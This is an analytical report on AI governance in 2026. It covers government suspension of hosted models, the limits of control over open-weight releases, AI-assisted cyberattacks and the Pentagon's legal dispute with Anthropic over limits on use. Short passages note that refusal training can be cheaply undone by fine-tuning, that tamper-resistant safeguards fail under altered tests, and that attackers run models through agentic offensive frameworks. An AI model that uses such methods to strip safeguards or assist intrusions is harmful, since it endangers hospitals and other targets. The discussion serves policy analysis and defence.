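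An institute without such powers can still influence customers and legislators by publishing what it finds. AISI's public tests are among the best evidence on the substitution lag. In June 2026, however, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If CAISI does not publish its results, nobody outside the government can check whether an order like the one against Fable had a technical basis.

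### Where executive power runs out

Commerce could shut down Fable because an American company ran it. It had no such power over Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.3 two months after Fable returned. The government can use an export rule to forbid an American company to send weights abroad. The Biden administration wrote such a rule for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it was rescinding it. The government can't use an export rule to recall weights that have already been downloaded, and chip controls mainly affect models that a foreign company has not yet trained.

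The August framework does not cover open models, and officials also specified that nothing in it should restrict an open model after its release. An American developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which would give attackers much more than a hosted service with safeguards would. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid a 30-day wait, but a framework meant to keep hacking abilities from attackers should not exempt the riskier kind of release from review.

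Orders aimed at a single company also invite suspicion. The Trump administration was already in a long dispute with Anthropic when Commerce sent its letter, and companies that compete with a developer may be among the first to report its faults. An official told Axios that Commerce had not acted against other models because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That may be true, and the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence that the administration was not simply punishing Anthropic. But because the threshold is classified and the letter was private, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was fair or vindictive.

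Republicans raised doubts too. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, warned in CyberScoop of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and thought Biden's flawed rules had at least been predictable. At the July hearing, Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

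He has a point that a new model can make detailed rules obsolete in months. A short procedural rule would stay useful longer. Congress could let Commerce suspend a hosted model at once, but require the department to give the developer its evidence within two days. The suspension would end after two weeks unless CAISI confirmed the danger in writing and a senior official published a summary. Under this rule, Commerce could still have suspended Fable on the night of 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to show that Amazon's technique gave attackers something that Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

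## Dealing with models whose weights are already public

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline in an evening because every request to it passed through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. No official can do that with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone may already have a copy, and the copies work without the developer's help.

### What publication changes

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in practice. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey an order to delete it. The other 100 still have copies identical to the original, and any of them can share it again.

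The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It might learn about an attack from a newspaper, and even then it would have no user account to close.

Built-in refusals give little protection either. A developer teaches a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and later training can undo the adjustment at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its skills in place. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model should therefore judge it by what it can do without its safeguards.

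### Who publishes the strongest models

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index that Raschka used. Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Chinese models also lead in use. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many models, so its figures leave out people who run a downloaded copy themselves.

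No American or European body can make Moonshot or Z.ai keep its next model's weights private. A law may be written to cover both companies, but they are based in China, and courts there are very unlikely to collect fines for a foreign regulator.

In January 2025 Commerce put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List, one of its stronger tools, so exporters need a licence to send the company American technology. Z.ai still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. The list mainly governs what others send to the company, and someone who downloads weights sends it nothing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) nonetheless describes a listing as a way to block American access to a Chinese laboratory's technology. As of October, Commerce had listed no Chinese open-weight developer for allegedly distilling American models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight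 Models*.

The US government could instead discourage Americans from using Chinese models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that in late August the White House was considering a ban despite objections from Nvidia and other companies. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had decided against one. By November officials were discussing a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule might win customers for American developers, but it wouldn't stop attackers from using Chinese models.

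The Chinese government does have power over these companies. But its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little about weights that someone downloads in Europe.

### What a developer can do before release

The most promising technical measure is to keep a dangerous subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out text about dangerous biology. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and they resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. GLM-5.3 is also about 46 times as large, and a larger model may be better at working out what its developer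 left out.

Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking, because a model learns much of its hacking skill from the same code it uses to learn programming. But a developer can still choose which skills to strengthen later in training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on finding vulnerabilities, and skipping that stage would probably have made the published model worse at hacking and somewhat less useful to defenders.

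Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive later training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that held through thousands of training steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to the test could make such safeguards fail. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who has the weights can keep trying in private. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 87%.

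A developer can also attach a licence to the weights. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists several licences with special conditions. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Lambert lists an added security review for companies above $10 billion in GLM-5.3's licence, though reports of the model's release described the licence as plain MIT. He notes that many of these terms have not been tested in court. Licence terms also will not deter criminals who are willing to break into a hospital.

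An outside check before release would help, but the voluntary White House review exempts American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials might require a review later if an exempt model's abilities jumped, but a review then would be too late for weights that are already public.

### Hosts, cloud companies and chips

Hosting sites can take a model down, which makes it harder to find. This works slightly better for large models. GLM-5.3 fills about 320 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so fewer people will keep copies of it than of a small image generator. But even a few copies are enough for a model to keep spreading.

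Running a model that large takes a server with several specialised chips, and many attackers would have to rent one. A cloud company can check who its customers are and look for attacks leaving its network. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. A cloud company that offers the model as a service has roughly the same control as a developer that hosts its own model. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, so an American regulator could oversee that use. But an attacker can choose a provider in another country, pay with a stolen identity or run a smaller model at home.

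The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. These controls can slow the training of the next model and make it more expensive to serve, but they have no effect on weights that are already public. Smugglers also evade them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. If one company had all of them in a single cluster, running at 40% of an H100's peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 55 days, or one of 10^26 in a year and a half.

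So smuggling on that scale could support a good model but would leave a company well behind the largest American training programmes. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post reported in November 2026 that renewed attention to unpunished cases of diverted Nvidia chips was putting pressure on the administration to act. Tracing those chips could show how dealers evade the controls. Stricter controls might delay Moonshot's next model by some months, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain as available as before.

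The administration has also been inconsistent about what it wants to withhold. The day the Justice Department announced the smuggling case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.

### Acts, materials and repairs

Other controls, such as the laws against computer intrusion, apply no matter which model a person used. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But criminal laws do little against the many hackers who work from countries that will not extradite them.

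Biology offers another point of control, because a dangerous design can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins, but after an update it caught an average of 97% of those most likely to work. Screening protects the public only if nearly all suppliers do it, since a buyer needs just one that doesn't. Hacking has no similar point of control, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

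The best remaining defence against hacking is to fix vulnerable software. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month in which nine public bodies used AI to search their own systems for weaknesses. They spent £13,000 on tokens in total and fixed every critical weakness they found. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*.

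Patching quickly can be risky. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. Yet hurried patching seems to have caused some of the American technology outages in November. A hospital that installs an untested patch may shut down its own records system, while an attacker whose tool crashes can start again. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that this kind of freedom will favour attackers in the short term, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

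### What the EU AI Act waives

The European Union's AI Act treats open-weight models more leniently than hosted ones. It exempts a provider from some obligations if a free and open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and if the weights, the architecture and information on usage are public. Most of these exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.

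| Duty | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Waived | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Waived | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Waived | Required |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Required |

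Large models can fall above or below the threshold of 10^25 operations. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses about 55 billion at a time, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 30 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning would add to the total.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, models also lose the open-source exemptions if their licences restrict who may use them or for what purpose. Moonshot's special terms for large companies therefore probably disqualify Kimi K3, whatever its training compute. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a person who makes an open-weight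 model dangerous would usually have no duties as a provider, though criminal law would still apply to an attack.

If the Commission orders a dangerous open model off the European market, it can only stop European companies from hosting or selling the model.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers directed models through intrusions with *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that security professionals originally used to test defences. They used either cheap open models or hosted models, buying access to the latter from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) names Artex as the framework receiving the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

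The security firm CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui said many get by with older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes of receiving very basic instructions, as Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

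This is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models and don't need new ones, but weaker evidence about how much harm open weights have added. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks are also noisy on a network, so defenders can detect them, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. Some attackers didn't need open weights because they bought illicit access to hosted models.

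The timing is also not entirely clear. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. Both may be true, because attackers can break in faster through old weaknesses without exploiting the newly discovered ones. Neither statement includes a count of attacks.

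Japan does count reports of personal data leaks caused by unauthorised access. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists 166 reports from companies in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate was about five times as high in October as in September.

The commission does not mention AI in this document. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, says that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, but gives no breakdown. The figures are also preliminary and count reports, not attacks. If a contractor loses its clients' data, both the contractor and the clients may report the same event. At September's rate, companies would have filed about 162 reports in those 16 days, so a single attack on a contractor with 670 clients could account for the whole increase.

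In one such attack on 13 November, hackers hit KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, and the resulting breaches affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, the attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. But shared suppliers probably aren't the only cause. A private survey described in the same article attributed 52 of November's 237 breach cases to providers of cloud services for businesses, leaving 185 with other causes.

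The spread of the frameworks and CrowdStrike's account of older models are both reasons for caution about blaming GLM-5.3, whose weights appeared in late August, just before the British and Japanese increases. To find out whether it was responsible, investigators would have to identify the model used in a representative sample of breaches. If most of the attackers used old models against known weaknesses, reserving the strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders would have prevented few of these attacks. That restriction could still protect well-defended targets that older models cannot break into.

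### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly. Researchers can examine its internal connections, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change or retire it at any time. Lambert, who helps build open models, argues that this openness supports education and safety research. Weights alone allow only part of this work. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

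Competition is another benefit. In September Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla has campaigned for open software for decades, so it is not neutral, but its examples show uses that a large supplier might neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

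A company with its own copy of a model also doesn't depend on one supplier or one government. Fable 5's users had no such protection in June, but Hugging Face's staff could use GLM-5.2 in July when hosted models refused their requests.

Assessors have to weigh these benefits against the risk that publication adds, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls the *marginal risk*. An assessor names a specific threat, such as stealing passwords from hospital staff, and estimates how serious it already is with existing tools and defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of how much the open model adds to the threat and how easily defenders could respond. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails may add little risk if criminals already have several other models that do.

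OpenAI applied a similar test before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It remained weaker than OpenAI's hosted o3, and in biology it was at most slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. This kind of test is much more informative than one of the model's refusals, though OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result.

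Comparing a new open model only with those already public can mislead if each release raises the baseline. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more effective than the last one did, and every developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten releases, the attacker is about 2.6 times as effective. Assessors should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026. For hacking, they should ask whether defenders have had time to fix the vulnerabilities the new model can find.

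### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop powerful software from spreading. In the early 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 computers.

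Strong encryption spread abroad despite U.S. export rules. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which the export rules did not restrict, and volunteers overseas later scanned PGP code from printed books. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The Clinton administration lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

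The weakened products caused security problems even fifteen years after the rule was repealed. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This exposed Americans as well as the foreigners whose messages the rule had been meant to keep readable.

When one country restricts open weights, copies still cross its borders easily, foreign suppliers replace the restricted models, and the restriction falls hardest on the companies that obey it. A restriction on American open models alone would not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would remove Ergo, its strongest American alternative.

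A skilled programmer could write good encryption software at home, whereas a leading AI model requires expensive chips and a large team. Because few organisations can supply such a model, controls on chips and agreements among suppliers have a better chance of working than the encryption controls of the 1990s had. Delay is also more useful now. Slowing the spread of a hacking model by six months gives defenders time to repair the flaws it would have found, while the same delay achieved very little with a good cipher, which stays useful for decades.

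Encryption also mostly protects its users, and the public became safer as more people used it. Hacking ability helps attackers and defenders alike, so its spread isn't obviously good. American courts may also treat encryption code and model weights differently. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that encryption source code was protected speech, partly because programmers use it to express ideas to one another, although the court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing. That argument is harder to make for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

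### What the United States and China have agreed

Only the Chinese government can compel Moonshot or Z.ai to hold back a model, so any limit on the strongest open weights would need its cooperation. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

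Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment, which the White House put in writing, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

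None of the commitments described so far limits the publication of weights or sets a hacking test that both countries would accept. For open-weight models, the most useful commitment may be the incident channel. With a working channel and a pause before release, like Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3, each government could warn the other's hospitals and power companies before a dangerous model became public. China has reason to want such warnings too. Its companies also run vulnerable software, and Martin reported in September that its top intelligence official had voiced similar concerns about AI and cyberattacks.

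## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Most of the controls described so far are meant to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, but in early 2026 Anthropic insisted on limits for the US military. The company let the Pentagon use Claude for nearly everything. The two exceptions were mass surveillance of Americans and *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon wanted no exceptions. It replaced Anthropic with a competitor and tried to cut the company off from other customers. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether that was legal.

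### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

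In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand a general policy by telling the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

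Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

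The $200 million contract was not worth much to Anthropic, which takes in that amount in about 26 hours at its third-quarter 2026 revenue. Hegseth's ban on contractors was far more threatening. According to *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026), eight of the ten biggest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products, and any of them that sold to the military would have had to choose between Anthropic and that business.

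Governments can use purchasing to govern AI because a large customer can set conditions without waiting for a new law. The Pentagon used this power to demand that Anthropic remove its limits on use, though it could have used it to demand better testing or tighter security for model weights. A *supply-chain-risk designation* goes further than declining to buy, because it also stops other contractors from using the product in their work for the department.

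### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Sam Altman later admitted the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had wanted the contract itself to forbid those uses.

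Suppose officials buy the phone-location records of a million Americans and want a model to search them for suspicious patterns. Anthropic's terms would let the company object that this was mass surveillance, even if the purchase was legal. OpenAI's original terms would have allowed the search if it was lawful, and the government's own lawyers would have been the first to decide whether it was.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and users organised a boycott. By 2 March Altman had posted amended terms under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Tillipman doubts that the surveillance clause prohibits much. The word "intentionally" may leave out information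 about Americans that the system collects as a by-product of another task, and the reference to applicable laws leaves the government to interpret them.

OpenAI's technical controls may matter more than its contract. OpenAI says that the model runs only in the cloud, that the company controls access and can update the classifiers that screen requests, and that its staff with security clearances are involved in the deployment. It could therefore block a forbidden use before it happened, whereas a lawsuit over a contract usually comes months later. But Hegseth had told the department to use models free from policy limits on lawful military work. If OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful request, it is unclear whether the filters or the "any lawful use" clause would prevail.

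Anthropic had the stricter contract but much weaker means of enforcing it. It could not see the military's prompts, and once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. Apart from any refusals trained into the model, the company depended on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

### Two laws and two results

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

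| | Section 3252, from a 2010 defence law | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one | Required beforehand, except in urgent cases |
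| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Congress wrote both laws to guard against sabotage. Rozenshtein noted in February that the government had issued only one earlier order under the 2018 law, against a Swiss security firm with reported Russian ties.

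In March, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction against the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

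In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But nobody disputed the evidence that Anthropic had no access to the models once they were in use, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left it arguing only that it could not trust the company.

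Judge Lin concluded that this distrust came mostly from Anthropic's public criticism, so the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Only days before signing the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after he signed it, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

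In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite conclusion about the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

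Anthropic argued that the law covers only people with hostile intentions. The majority disagreed, interpreting "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on that reading, the Pentagon had to consider what Anthropic did, not why. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

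Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Using the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

To illustrate her warning, suppose a company sells the army mapping software that is licensed for 500 users and locks out the 501st. The company has controlled how its product works and declined to allow a use, but few people would call that sabotage. On the majority's reading, the secretary could blacklist this company, but only after also finding that excluding it is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Those findings depend heavily on the secretary's own judgement, and judges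 usually defer to it.

### Why the judges read the same events differently

The statutes' wording explains part of the split. One refers to "an adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company that openly negotiates its terms, while the other refers to "any person", which certainly includes such a company. The courts also disagreed about the facts and about why the Pentagon had acted.

In one case the government cited, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record showed the CDC was dissatisfied. The dispute over the overseas operation began with a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to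 that use.

Both episodes are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military system, though they better support the majority's narrower point that Claude might not do what an officer expects. At the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only one supplier.

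The majority relied on the order of events in its free speech analysis. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it the 2025 agreement. Officials also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. They acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

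The chronology is good evidence that the contract was the main issue. But Michael also wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". That makes it hard to argue that the company's public statements played no part in its designation as a security risk. Henderson did not decide this question, because she thought the designation was already unlawful under the statute.

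On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open that month, with no settlement.

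If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it cannot bar those contractors from using Claude for anything else. Some may stop using it anyway. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon may prefer dropping them to proving which employees used Claude for which project.

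### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander must know before an operation begins whether the equipment will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Officers under attack can't wait for an answer. Voters can also remove a president but not Anthropic's leaders. Few people would want Lockheed Martin to choose the missions for a fighter jet it sold to the military, and Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, accepts the same principle.

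Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed his own brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

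This is a strong argument for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Lin agreed that it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The argument is much weaker as a reason to tell every defence contractor to cut all ties with Anthropic, since a contractor's accounting department can use Claude without affecting any operation.

Anthropic had a different argument for each exception. On autonomous weapons, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions where a mistake could kill people. Developers know more than their customers about how their models fail, so their warnings about reliability are useful to the military. The Pentagon could test Anthropic's claim, and the case for the exception should weaken as models become more reliable.

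Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A person would need years to read and combine a million people's public posts, purchases and movements, but a model might do it in days. Each record may be legal to obtain even if legislators would have forbidden the combined result had they thought of it. This is a serious concern, but it is a judgement about what the law ought to be, and skill at building models gives a company no special authority to make that judgement.

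Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to decide. He asks readers to imagine a different administration in 2029, and a company such as xAI that refuses to let the government use its models to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Some of the people who supported Anthropic's limits would probably object to xAI's. He also writes that "only legislation creates constraints that survive a change of AI supplier", because a company's refusal does not restrain the government if another company will sell it the same thing.

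Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion by examining the weaknesses of contracts. A contract binds only those who sign it, and the public often can't read it. If the government breaks the terms, the supplier must usually keep working and seek money later. The supplier may be able to end the contract, but by then the forbidden use has already happened. Anthropic's agreement was outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, and a supplier with such an agreement may lack even the standard dispute procedure unless it negotiated one.

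Both are right that Congress has the better claim to decide. But Congress may not act, and "any lawful use" would then include uses that no law prohibits because older laws didn't anticipate them. Until Congress passes a statute, a supplier's refusal at least makes the disagreement public.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's limits failed to restrain the Pentagon almost at once, because the department had a replacement agreement within hours. This was always likely, since the Pentagon needed only one other company willing to supply it without them. If three other companies could supply the military, and each independently had a 70% chance of insisting on the same two exceptions, the chance that all three would insist would be only about 34%. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

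Replacing Claude took longer than signing a new agreement. The military was reportedly still using it in operations in Iran when Hegseth announced the designation. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude fell around the beginning of September.

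The government also kept working with Anthropic where it had no obvious substitute. In April the company briefed officials on its Mythos model and gave government partners access. According to news reports, the NSA began using it, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a security risk. Having the best hacking model probably gave Anthropic more bargaining power than anything in its contract did, but only until another supplier caught up.

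Anthropic's refusal had some effect on a competitor's terms. OpenAI added its surveillance clause after the public protests, and it might not have done so if Anthropic had quietly agreed in February. But the clause applies only to OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI did not gain the power to decide what counts as surveillance. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

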